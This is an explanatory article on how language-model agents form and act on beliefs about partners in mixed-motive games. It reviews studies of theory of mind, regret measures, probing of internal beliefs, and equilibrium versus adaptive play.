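# How language-model agents misjudge other agents in mixed-motive games

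## What must an agent know about its partner, and where can it go wrong?

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer text. It becomes an agent when further code lets it act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. The harness writes the prompt, carries out the model's output as an action, records the result and runs the model again, so the agent can adjust its actions to what has happened so far.

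Language-model agents increasingly interact with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives examples ranging from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle. When one model serves one user, their interests mostly align. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, as more agents act for more people, their interactions become mixed-motive, meaning that their interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both gain if they reach a deal, but each gains more if the price moves in its favor. Each is the other's partner, a term that includes rivals and counterparties in a negotiation as well as allies.

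An agent's best move in a mixed-motive game usually depends on what its partner will do, which in turn depends on what the partner believes and wants. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Psychologists have long tested it in children with stories like the one about Maxi, a boy who puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. Children are asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home. To answer correctly, they must distinguish where it is from where Maxi thinks it is. In the original 1983 experiment, as van Duijn and colleagues recount, none of the three-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, while 86% of the children between six and nine did.

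Language models often pass tests of this kind, but they may be doing so from memory, since the stories and their answers are widely available online. Small changes to a story, such as making the cupboard doors transparent, can sharply lower a model's score. The tests also only require an answer about Maxi, while an agent in a game has to choose a move of its own and gains or loses by it.

### Three games

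An agent's partner model is its representation of what a partner believes, wants or will do. The agent may state this model in words or hold it internally. Three small games show how much the model has to contain. In each table, the agent picks a row and the partner picks a column, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. Each cell gives the agent's points, then the partner's. The agent's best response is the row that earns it the most points, given what the partner does or is likely to do.

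The prisoner's dilemma below uses the payoffs from *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), an argument about how researchers should test theory of mind in language models.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Agent defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If the two play only once, an agent that maximizes its own points doesn't need a model of its partner, because defecting earns more either way. It earns 10 instead of 8 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 0 against a defector. If both agents defect for this reason, they get 5 each, when they could have had 8 each by cooperating.

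Repetition changes this, because a partner can make its later moves depend on the agent's earlier ones. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) works out a case with two kinds of player. One always defects. The other, which he calls Trigger, cooperates until its partner defects and then never cooperates again. After each round there is a 0.6 chance of another. With the payoffs above, an agent that plays Trigger can expect 20 points in total against another Trigger player and 7.5 against a constant defector. An agent that always defects can expect 17.5 and 12.5 against the same two partners. Trigger is then the better choice only if the chance that the partner is also a Trigger player exceeds 2/3. So in the repeated game the agent needs to know the rule by which its partner will react, which is more demanding than knowing the partner's next move.

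Skyrms argues that repetition has turned the game into a stag hunt, where two hunters can each catch a hare alone, or catch a stag if both go after it.

| Stag hunt | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a stag hunt, both players most prefer the outcome where they hunt stag together, and neither gains by deserting a partner who is certain to come. But each risks hunting stag alone, so the agent needs a partner model that gives a fairly accurate probability that the partner will hunt stag.

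In the battle of the sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different ones. The payoffs again come from Riemer and colleagues.

| Battle of the sexes | Partner picks Bach | Partner picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks Bach | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Agent picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

The agent should pick its favourite, Bach, if the chance that the partner will also pick Bach exceeds 7/17, or about 0.41. By the same calculation, the partner, which prefers Stravinsky, picks Bach only if it thinks the chance that the agent will pick Bach exceeds 10/17, or about 0.59. If both insist on their favourites, both get nothing. Over many rounds they can take turns, which earns each an average of 8.5, but the agent has to recognise that they are taking turns and know whose turn it is.

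In the last two games, the partner's move depends on what the partner expects of the agent. An agent's order of theory of mind is the number of nested steps in its reasoning about others. At order 1, the agent predicts what the partner will do. At order 2, it also predicts what the partner thinks the agent will do, as in "she will hunt stag, because she thinks I will". A stag hunter whose partner reasons carefully cannot predict the partner's move well without some order 2 reasoning, since the partner's willingness to join the hunt depends on what it thinks of the agent.

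This is harder in larger groups. Skyrms quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because they can easily know each other's mind, while a thousand people could hardly manage it. In a stag hunt that needs all ten people, if the other nine each turn up independently with the same probability, that probability must exceed about 97% before hunting stag becomes the better bet.

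### From observation to response

Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, list the tasks of playing a game as understanding it, inferring what the opponents will do and responding suitably. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, separate what a model observes from what it believes, and what it believes from how it acts. Together, these accounts describe an agent that observes its partner, forms a belief about what the partner is like, uses that belief to predict the partner's next move, and chooses a response. A belief here is a probability assigned to something the agent cannot see, such as a partner's strategy or hidden card.

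An agent must give its partner's past moves the right weight, even when the prompt lists them all, as it does in many experiments. Sobotka and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B using probes, simple statistical tools trained to recover facts about the game from the models' internal activity. They found that the models' internal record of play favoured the first and most recent rounds. Such an agent could overrate a partner who behaved well at the start and again recently, but badly for a long stretch in between.

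An agent can also take in the evidence and still report an inaccurate belief. When Sobotka and colleagues asked the same models about the hidden facts in words, the answers were less accurate than the probes' readings in four of five comparisons. An agent that writes down its view of a partner and plans from what it wrote may therefore be using a less accurate view than the one it holds internally.

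A language model can fail to predict even a partner that always makes the same move. In one of Riemer and colleagues' tests (2025), Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, reasoning step by step, correctly predicted such a partner's next move in only 33.5% of rock-paper-scissors rounds, about as often as it would have by guessing.

An agent can also predict its partner's behaviour correctly and fail to act on that prediction. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments by Akata and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 played the battle of the sexes. It could predict a turn-taking pattern when asked about it, but kept choosing its own favourite option in every round. This is a belief-action gap, a difference between what an agent's beliefs would justify and what it does.

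An outside observer normally sees only the agent's final step, its move, so two errors can cancel out unnoticed. In a stag hunt, an agent might wrongly expect its partner to hunt hare, then respond wrongly to that belief by hunting stag. Its move would look the same as that of an agent that had made neither error.

### A stag hunt with a wrong belief

The stag hunt is simple enough to trace an error from belief to reputation. Hunting stag earns the agent 4 if its partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, so if the partner hunts stag with probability p, the agent earns 4p on average. Hunting hare always earns 3, so stag has the higher average payoff only if p exceeds 3/4. An agent that has no idea what its partner will do, and so sets p at 1/2, should hunt hare.

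Suppose an agent believes p is 0.6 when it is really 0.9. It expects 2.4 points from stag, so it hunts hare and collects 3. Stag was really worth 3.6, so the agent loses 0.6 points on average. Its partner does much worse, because nine times in ten it hunts stag alone and gets nothing. To the partner, it looks as if the agent let it down for a safe payoff. But the agent may have wanted the joint hunt as much as anyone, and chosen hare because that was the best response to what it believed.

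Other agents would have made the same choice for different reasons. In each row of this table, the true probability is 0.9 and the agent hunts hare.

| What the agent believes | What the agent wants | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | As many points as possible | The belief: hare is the best response to 0.6 |
| p = 0.9 | As many points as possible | The response: stag is the best response to 0.9 |
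| p = 0.9 | To finish ahead of its partner | Nothing, by the agent's own lights |

The agent in the bottom row scores each outcome as its own points minus the partner's. Hunting hare puts it 3 points ahead whenever the partner hunts stag, while hunting stag can at best produce a tie. Better information about the partner would lead the agent in the top row to hunt stag, but it wouldn't change this agent's choice.

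A wrong belief lowers an agent's payoff only if it changes what the agent does. An agent that estimates p at 0.76 when the true value is 0.99 loses nothing, because it hunts stag anyway. With the same true value, an agent that estimates 0.74 hunts hare and gives up 0.96 points per hunt. Riemer and colleagues note that some prediction errors matter more than others for the decision that follows. A score that averages all errors can therefore rank two agents in the wrong order.

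A wrong belief can also become true because the agent acts on it. If the hunters meet again, the partner has seen the agent choose hare, so its estimate of the probability that the agent will hunt stag may drop below 3/4. If it does, the partner will have good reason to hunt hare and will do so from then on, which makes the agent's pessimism correct. Skyrms notes that where nearly everyone hunts hare, hare gives the best payoff, so players who adjust towards the best payoff will keep hunting it. Both hunters would have to change their beliefs about each other before stag became worth the risk.

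### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer and colleagues precisely distinguish knowing what a partner will do from acting well on that knowledge. They define literal theory of mind as accuracy in predicting or describing another agent, and measure it as the distance between what the partner did over a series of rounds and what the agent predicted. The definition is deliberately broad and allows comparisons of moves or of the intentions, beliefs and emotions behind them. In their own experiments, they use the percentage of moves the agent predicts correctly.

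Functional theory of mind is success in adapting one's own actions to the particular partner one faces. Its measure is regret, the reward an agent loses by not playing the best available response to its partner's actual policy. Over T rounds,

Regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over t = 1, 2, …, T,

where rₜ is the reward the agent obtained in round t and r*ₜ is the reward that the best response would have obtained. Zero is perfect.

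Rock-paper-scissors shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the partner plays Rock in every round. The best response is Paper, which scores 1 each time. An agent that plays the three moves equally often averages (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0, so its regret is 1 point a round, or 100 points over a hundred rounds. That same agent might correctly answer "Rock" every time someone asks for the partner's next move. Its literal theory of mind would then be flawless, even though it plays no better than an agent that ignores its partner.

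An even mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors cannot be beaten on average, whereas an agent that has settled on Paper can be exploited by a partner that played Rock as bait and then switches to Scissors. The even mixture is also the game's Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by departing from it alone. Riemer and colleagues accept that equilibrium play may be the right aim in a closed system of only AI agents. But they argue that language models mostly deal with people and with other agents that play imperfectly, and that a policy designed for the worst case gives up much of the available payoff against them. That seems right for judging whether an agent understands its partner, because a strategy that is the same against everyone cannot show that understanding.

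The same idea gives a measure of how much an agent needs a partner model in a given game. The measure is the average regret from playing the best response to one partner against another drawn at random. For rock-paper-scissors against partners who each repeat a single move, Riemer and colleagues get 1 point a round. For the three games above, with each kind of single-move partner equally likely, the average regret is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in the stag hunt and 4.25 in the battle of the sexes. The point scales differ, so the last two figures are not directly comparable. The zero confirms that an agent can play the prisoner's dilemma optimally against such partners without knowing anything about them.

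Regret doesn't measure kindness. If a partner cooperates in every round of the prisoner's dilemma whatever the agent does, the best response is to defect, and an agent that cooperates adds 2 points of regret per round. The best response also takes into account how the partner will react, so against a Trigger player, defecting early lowers the agent's total score. Calculating regret requires working out the best response, which is easy with a scripted partner (a computer player that follows a known rule) but often impossible in a negotiation. When it is impossible, researchers use the points the agent earned instead.

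Literal scores can also miss errors that change an agent's move. In the stag hunt, the agent that believes p is 0.6 will predict "stag", because stag is the more likely move. It will be right nine times in ten, as often as an agent with the correct belief. Both agents therefore get the same score, although the one with the correct belief hunts stag and the other hunts hare. To distinguish them, a test would have to measure the probability each agent assigns to stag.

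To find the source of an agent's losses, Riemer and colleagues also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who takes the agent's predictions as true and responds to them perfectly. If this player does well and the agent does badly, the predictions were good enough and the agent failed to use them. An agent can also do well without predicting anything, because the definition of functional theory of mind doesn't require an explicit picture of the partner's mind. For example, an agent that simply repeats whatever has worked will drift towards Paper against a constant Rock player.

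### Skill and disposition

Cooperative skill is the ability to achieve cooperation, and cooperative disposition is the inclination to seek it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* similarly distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Theory of mind is mostly a skill, since it serves an agent that wants to exploit its partner just as well as one that wants to help. The Foundation is looking for agents that reach mutually beneficial outcomes even when some of the others are out to exploit them. An agent that always cooperates cannot do this, so a cooperative disposition is different from pure altruism.

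Agents can lack the skill to cooperate even when their interests don't conflict. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents working together performed much worse than a single agent given the same total workload. Hammond and colleagues call failures among agents with the same goal miscoordination, and failures among agents with different goals conflict. In a mixed-motive game, either could explain any bad outcome, so it is easy to mistake an agent's misjudgment of its partner for ill will.

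Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, similarly distinguish how much agents want to cooperate from whether they have what makes cooperation possible, such as a way to communicate or the ability to predict each other. They treat beliefs about the other agent as a cause in its own right, because those beliefs can affect both what an agent expects to gain from helping and how much it cares about the other's success. Their example is an agent that cooperates with a copy of itself. An agent that does so out of concern for the group should continue when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, while one that does so because copies usually share its goals should stop. Both motives produce the same behavior until the rewards diverge, so telling them apart takes experiments designed for the purpose.

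Misjudging its partner can also make an agent look more cooperative than it is. If the numbers in the stag hunt are reversed, so that the agent believes p is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, the agent hunts stag and looks like a loyal partner, but loses 0.6 points a hunt by doing so. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that this kind of cooperation, which comes from strategic incompetence, can be mistaken for evidence of safe behaviour and may disappear once the agent gets better at the game.

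## Can language models adapt to a partner with a simple, fixed strategy?

The easiest partner to adapt to is one that makes the same move every time. Riemer and colleagues had language models play a hundred rounds against such partners in rock-paper-scissors, the battle of the sexes and the prisoner's dilemma, and most of the models did badly. Llama 2 and Mixtral date from 2023, Llama 3 and Mistral Large 2 from 2024, and the newest model, a small relative of DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. Later models play rock-paper-scissors much better, but the older experiments are still useful because they measured the models' predictions and their play separately in the same games.

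### A hundred rounds of Rock

In every round, the prompt listed the payoffs, all earlier moves and each player's points. In each game, the partner repeated a single move, Rock, Paper or Scissors, which the researchers chose at random. For comparison, they ran a simple learner that kept a table of what each of its moves had earned, given what both players did in the previous round. The learner wasn't given the payoffs in advance, but it started with optimistic estimates, so it tried every move before settling on one. It used a second table, of counts, to predict the partner's next move.

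| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Points lost per round | Loss if it had acted perfectly on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Llama 2 70B, without chat training | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |

The learner lost about 8 points over a whole game, and much of that loss must have come from trying out the wrong moves. An agent that picks at random loses 1 point a round, so Llama 2 70B Chat played only slightly better than random, even though it correctly predicted more than nine moves in ten.

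Those predictions are less impressive than they look, because the model could make them by copying a pattern. The researchers had it finish a sentence about what the other player chose, after a history full of sentences with the same ending. When they asked Mixtral a direct question instead, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it to chance level. So part of the gap between prediction and play comes from how the researchers asked, but part of it remains in the question format. Mixtral lost 0.881 points a round in that format, and would have lost 0.606 if it had made perfect use of its own answers.

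Riemer and colleagues used three games partly to rule out kindness as the explanation for models' failure to play the best response. A tendency to be nice might keep a model from exploiting its partner, but in the battle of the sexes the best response helps both players. Mixtral correctly predicted 97.3% of its partner's moves in that game and still lost 2.055 points a round. It would have lost 4.25 by choosing at random and 0.216 by using its predictions perfectly.

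### Telling the model what the partner will do

Perhaps the models made good predictions but did not recall them when choosing a move. The researchers tested this by putting Mixtral's own prediction into the prompt before it moved, a method called social chain-of-thought. In rock-paper-scissors, 92% of the inserted predictions were correct, yet Mixtral lost 0.643 points a round, no better than the 0.542 it lost without them.

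They then removed prediction from the task by telling Llama 3 70B Instruct in the prompt, always correctly, which move its partner was about to make. The moves had neutral names such as J and F, so the model couldn't rely on knowing that paper beats rock. The table gives the points lost per round.

| What Llama 3 70B had in its prompt | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
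|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and history | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| The same, plus the partner's next move | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| The same, plus a request to maximize points | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| The same, without the payoffs | 0.103 | 0.883 | 0.241 |
| The partner's next move, without the history | 1.275 | 2.060 | 0.206 |
| *Table-based learner* | *0.083* | *0.211* | *0.086* |

(Riemer and colleagues label the row without the history as though it added the history, but their discussion treats it as the condition that leaves it out.)

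An agent that knows its partner's move only has to compare two or three payoffs to choose its own. Llama 3 still did worse than a learner that had to discover both the partner's strategy and the payoffs.

The last two conditions suggest why. Removing the payoffs did little harm, and in rock-paper-scissors the model came close to the learner. The history showed what each move had earned, so the model could repeat whatever had won before. Without the history, the model had to work out the answer from the payoffs, and in rock-paper-scissors it lost 1.275 points a round. That is worse than random play and means the model chose the losing move more often than the winning one, even though the prompt stated what the partner would play.

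Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to reasoning over long prompts. That fits the prisoner's dilemma, where Llama 3 did well when the prompt included either the payoffs or the history but badly when it included both, but not the other two games, where the model did worst with the short prompt. A simpler explanation is that Llama 3 could imitate success but was poor at calculating a best response.

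### A partner that reacts

DeepSeek-R1 is a later kind of model that is trained to reason at length before answering. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. They also gave it partners that react to its moves. The partner copied the model's previous move in the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy called tit-for-tat, and did the same in the battle of the sexes. In rock-paper-scissors, it played the move that would have beaten the model's previous one.

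| Game | Partner | Moves predicted by the R1 model | Its loss per round | Learner's loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | One move | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.083 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Reacts | 38.6% | 0.906 | 0.224 |
| Battle of the sexes | One move | 97.2% | 0.126 | 0.211 |
| Battle of the sexes | Reacts | 94.5% | 0.045 | 0.468 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | One move | 83.1% | 0.121 | 0.086 |
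| Prisoner's dilemma | Reacts | 88.9% | 4.789 | 0.248 |

In rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always played the same move, the older pattern reversed. The model played almost perfectly, but when asked to predict its partner's moves, it got only 63.7% right. An agent acting on those stated predictions would have lost 0.544 points a round. Testing the model only with questions would therefore have underestimated how well it played.

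Some of the other good scores are weak evidence of adaptation. In the battle of the sexes, an agent that always chooses its own favourite against a copying partner collects 10 points in nearly every round, because the partner copies that choice. The agent doesn't need to model its partner. Likewise, in the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting is the best response to any partner that always plays the same move.

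An agent therefore achieves low regret in that condition by rarely cooperating. Each time it cooperates, it loses 2 points against a constant cooperator and 5 against a constant defector. If it meets both equally often and always cooperates, its regret averages 3.5 a round. Llama 2 70B Chat's regret was 2.889, which corresponds to cooperating about 83% of the time if it treated both partners alike. On the same assumption, the R1 model's regret of 0.121 corresponds to cooperating about 3% of the time.

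Against tit-for-tat, the best plan is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 99 × 8 + 10 = 802 points. Constant defection earns 10 points in the first round and 5 in each round after that, for a total of 505, so its regret is 2.97 points a round. An agent that always defects would therefore score almost perfectly against single-move partners and very poorly against tit-for-tat, as the R1 model did.

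The published figure of 4.789 is too large for the payoffs Riemer and colleagues print, however. Under those payoffs, every sequence of moves averages at least 5 points against exact tit-for-tat, so regret cannot go much above 3. Either that run used a different partner or different payoffs, or the number is wrong. Heavy losses are still plausible, since Llama 3 70B lost between 2.44 and 2.77 points a round against tit-for-tat under nine different prompts. Mistral Large 2 lost 2.581 when asked a plain question, but only 0.417 when it reasoned step by step after seeing three examples of good reasoning.

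Predicting a partner's next move correctly is not enough to adapt to its strategy, because the losses from defecting come later. According to *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), agents that only predict the next action and respond to it should not be expected to reach the outcomes that future rewards make possible. They have to infer the partner's whole strategy and compare how the game would continue under different choices.

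Trying to infer a partner's strategy can itself lose the agent points. An agent that cooperates from the start sees the same history whether its partner plays tit-for-tat, plays Trigger or cooperates unconditionally, and it can only tell them apart by defecting. If the partner cooperates unconditionally, the agent can then earn 2 extra points in every remaining round. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, defecting once and then returning to cooperation loses the agent 6 points overall. If the partner plays Trigger, the agent loses about 3 points a round for the rest of the game. An agent that might meet any of the three therefore can't guarantee zero regret, however well it reasons.

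### The case for equilibrium play

Some game theorists would object that Llama 2 did not fail against the partner that always played Rock, because its play was close to the equilibrium mixture. Much research on multi-agent learning aims for equilibrium, and a partner that has played Rock a hundred times may be trying to lure its opponent into a predictable response.

Riemer and colleagues reply that equilibrium play gives up points against people and imperfect agents, and that this loss grows with use. They also expect people to want an agent to adapt when it works with them, but not to exploit them when it is their adversary. They support safeguards for adversarial cases, and argue that these cases make it more important to measure adaptation, because the measurement shows how far a model could exploit someone.

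At least in rock-paper-scissors, the risk of a trap is a weak reason to ignore evidence that the partner keeps playing Rock. An agent that plays Paper gains a point each time the partner repeats Rock. If the partner switches to Scissors, the agent loses one point, sees the switch, and can go back to mixing its moves. Caution matters more when a single bad round causes a large loss or when the agent cannot see its partner's moves.

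The objection also assumes that a model which ignores its partner is playing the equilibrium. Regret alone cannot establish this, since an agent that always plays Rock has the same average regret, 1 point a round, against partners that each repeat a random move. Riemer and colleagues observed roughly even play, but newer models often fail to randomize. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models on matching pennies, where one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. Foster raised the matching player's prize for one of the two options. In equilibrium that player should still choose each option half the time, because anything else gives the opponent a pattern to exploit. When the prize was highest, the models chose the option with the larger prize in 95% to 99.7% of replies.

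In all 20 of the Claude Haiku 5.5 replies that Foster sampled from the other player's role, the model worked out the equilibrium but then argued for a single choice. When the prizes gave no reason to favour either option, the three commercial models in the matching role picked whichever option the prompt listed first in at least 348 of 360 replies. Their choices averaged out to an even split only because Foster kept swapping the order. This casts doubt on a more favourable result in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which found that 25 models came close to equilibrium in matching pennies. Affonso's prompts also shuffled the options, which could make a fixed preference for the first one look like random play.

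A random-number tool helped the models that used it. With the tool available, Foster could no longer detect any gain for an opponent who knew the habits of Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. Against the other four models, such an opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. The models made one-off choices against an unidentified stranger, so these results show how exploitable their default play is, not how well they adapt.

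*SAGE* (2026) describes a method that combines the two aims by starting a language model from an equilibrium strategy and then adjusting it to the opponent's tendencies. In direct matches, agents using this method broke even or better against five of ten opponents in a small version of poker, and against eight of ten in both Liar's Dice and the card game Goofspiel.

### Newer models and harder patterns

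A partner that always plays Rock is no longer much of a test for language models. The psychologists Brockbank and Vul built a harder test, using rock-paper-scissors bots that choose each move based on earlier moves or results. One bot, for example, usually plays the move that would beat its previous one. Each game lasts 300 rounds.

Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, tested GPT-4o against seven of these bots. When GPT-4o chose moves without reasoning first, it won no more often than chance against six of them. The researchers then built an agent around GPT-4o that proposes and checks explanations of the opponent's behaviour. Given a correct description of each bot's strategy, this agent won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven, which is close to the maximum because the bots deviated from their strategies about a tenth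 of the time. Llama 3 could not use its partner's next move even when the prompt stated it. This agent could use the description it was given, which suggests that it had mainly lacked the right hypothesis.

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B. They used 15 bots, eight of which tracked the player's patterns and tried to exploit them. Each model played 20 games against every bot, and the researchers compared the results with those of 411 people.

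Both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. They found the bots' patterns much sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates. They also made progress against two complex bots that people could barely beat, but neither people nor models did better than chance against the most complex rule-following bot. Against the two hardest bots that tracked their opponents, people did worse than chance, while the three stronger models did slightly better. GPT OSS 120B resembled the older models, and its win rate fell as the game history grew longer.

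To explain these results, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. A program scored well if it was simple and accurately predicted a player's next move. They ran the search separately for people and for each model, then examined the simplest program that did nearly as well as the best.

Each of these programs recorded the opponent's habits. The programs for people and GPT OSS 120B tracked how often the opponent had played each of the three moves. Those for the Gemini models used a nine-entry table of how often each move followed each previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 used a table with 27 entries. Wang and colleagues suggest that these more detailed models of the opponent explain the higher win rates.

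That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the programs don't establish it. They describe behaviour, and the researchers say they may not match how the models decide. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the model's real moves a likelihood of 0.491, compared with 0.333 for guessing, so it leaves much of the play unexplained. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro also differed from the one for people because it learned from what its unplayed moves would have earned as well as from the move it made. This could speed up learning without any better model of the opponent. All of the researchers worked for Google, which develops Gemini.

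None of the programs represented an opponent that was modelling the player in return. This order-1 modelling is enough against a bot with a fixed rule but leaves a player exposed to one that learns. Winning at rock-paper-scissors also doesn't guarantee good responses in other settings. Sobotka and colleagues found that in 8.5% of trials with two available actions, and 28.1% of trials with three, frontier models would have earned more by acting on their own stated beliefs.

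The nearest recent evidence on tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma comes from Affonso, who had models play ten-round games against scripted partners, including tit-for-tat, constant cooperators and constant defectors. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures were 62.8% and 0.4%, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in either case. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, which is close to the best response to tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, when cooperating could only lose it points.

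These models clearly react to what their partners do, whereas the R1 model apparently did not. But Affonso pooled the rates across partners and ran each frontier model only once in each pairing. Returning cooperation is right against tit-for-tat but loses points against a partner that would have cooperated anyway, so we can't tell from the pooled rates whether a model had worked out which of the two it was facing.

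## Do agents fail at forming beliefs about others or at acting on them?

Sobotka and colleagues used probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B during play to find out whether agents misread their partners or read them correctly and then choose badly. They found both failures. The models' beliefs became less accurate when an inference took several steps, and less responsive to evidence as a game went on. The models also often played worse than they could have, given their own beliefs.

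The three models, from 2024 and 2025, had to name their moves without writing out any reasoning. In the repeated matrix games, the model and its partner each chose A or B, and the payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10. The partner chose A with a fixed probability, which the model had to infer from past moves. In a version of Kuhn poker with three players and 20 cards, each player bet without seeing the others' cards. In The Chameleon, four players each gave a one-word clue to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, didn't know the word and had to bluff while the others tried to identify the chameleon.

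### Decoded and stated beliefs

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that later layers use. Sobotka and colleagues recorded one such list at the last point before the model named its move. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to estimate something about the game, such as the probability that the partner will play A. The researchers found the weights using games for which they knew the right answer, about 2,600 for the matrix games, and then tested the probe on other games.

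They call the probe's estimate the model's internal belief. To get the model's stated belief, they gave it the same history and asked it the question in words.

This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of correct answers while the model was given none. Suppose the model's internal estimate is always too high by a constant amount. The probe learns to subtract that error, but the model's own answer still includes it. So when the probe is more accurate, we know the model contains the information, but not that it could have reported it.

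A probe could also do the inference itself, by extracting the partner's past moves from the model's activity and counting them. To check this for Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the raw payoffs and moves. This predictor estimated the partner's probability of playing A nearly as well as the probe did, since counting past moves gives most of the answer. But it did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium or at telling which of two types the partner was. The probe did well above chance on both, so the model itself must have done part of the inference.

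Stated beliefs were more accurate than decoded ones only for the secret word in The Chameleon. That exception is weak evidence, because the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe for the secret word and used a cruder method instead.

### Combining inferences

Sobotka and colleagues then made the partner's type harder to infer. In the easiest version, the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A, and the model had to match the history to a type. In the two-step version, each type had different probabilities in red rounds and blue rounds. In the three-step version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would play in equilibrium before comparing that with the history.

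Probes on the larger models identified the type with accuracy above 0.75 in the one-step version and below 0.65 in the two-step version. With three steps, some results were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models' stated beliefs also became less accurate. A more flexible probe showed the same drop, so the information probably wasn't still there in a form the linear probe couldn't detect.

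The researchers acknowledge that the versions differ in more than the number of steps. For instance, splitting the history into red and blue rounds leaves fewer moves for estimating each probability.

Failing to identify the partner's type also didn't stop the models from playing well against it. When every prompt included the payoffs, Llama 3.1 70B chose the best response 94% of the time in the three-step version and Qwen3 32B 86%, both higher than in the one-step version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the history, which would be enough here because an agent that sees its partner play A in most rounds can respond to that without knowing why. They also suggest that the candidate strategies listed in the easier prompts may have distracted the models.

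The finding that the first and latest moves dominate a model's record of play comes from probing Llama 3.1 70B in round 15. The probe learned to recover those two moves after about 20 passes through its training data, but took longer to recover the moves in between. Sobotka and colleagues warn that a partner could exploit this pattern. This is still a prediction, because a move can be easy to decode without having much influence on the model's choice.

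### One update by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the correct change in a belief after new evidence. One of the study's prompts describes a partner that plays A either 28% or 63% of the time, depending on its type. To see how an update affects a decision, suppose the game is the battle of the sexes and A means Bach. The 63% type is then a Bach lover, and the 28% type is a Stravinsky lover.

An agent that thinks the two types equally likely expects Bach with probability (0.63 + 0.28)/2 = 0.455. This is above the 0.41 threshold for choosing Bach, so the agent chooses it. Its partner then picks Stravinsky, which a Bach lover does 37% of the time and a Stravinsky lover 72% of the time. The probability that the partner is a Bach lover falls to

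(0.5 × 0.37) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.72) = 0.34.

The probability that it will pick Bach next time is now 0.34 × 0.63 + 0.66 × 0.28, or about 0.40. That is just below the threshold, so the agent should switch to Stravinsky.

The same update is simpler in odds. The odds that the partner is a Bach lover start at 1, and the update multiplies them by 0.37/0.72, which is 0.51. This adds −0.67 to the log odds. An agent that reacts half as strongly adds only −0.33, ends up expecting Bach with probability 0.43, and stays with Bach, giving up about 0.2 points on average in the next round.

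Against a partner with a fixed strategy, the same observation should always change an agent's log odds by the same amount, however confident the agent already is. Growing confidence therefore doesn't justify log-odds updates that shrink as the game goes on.

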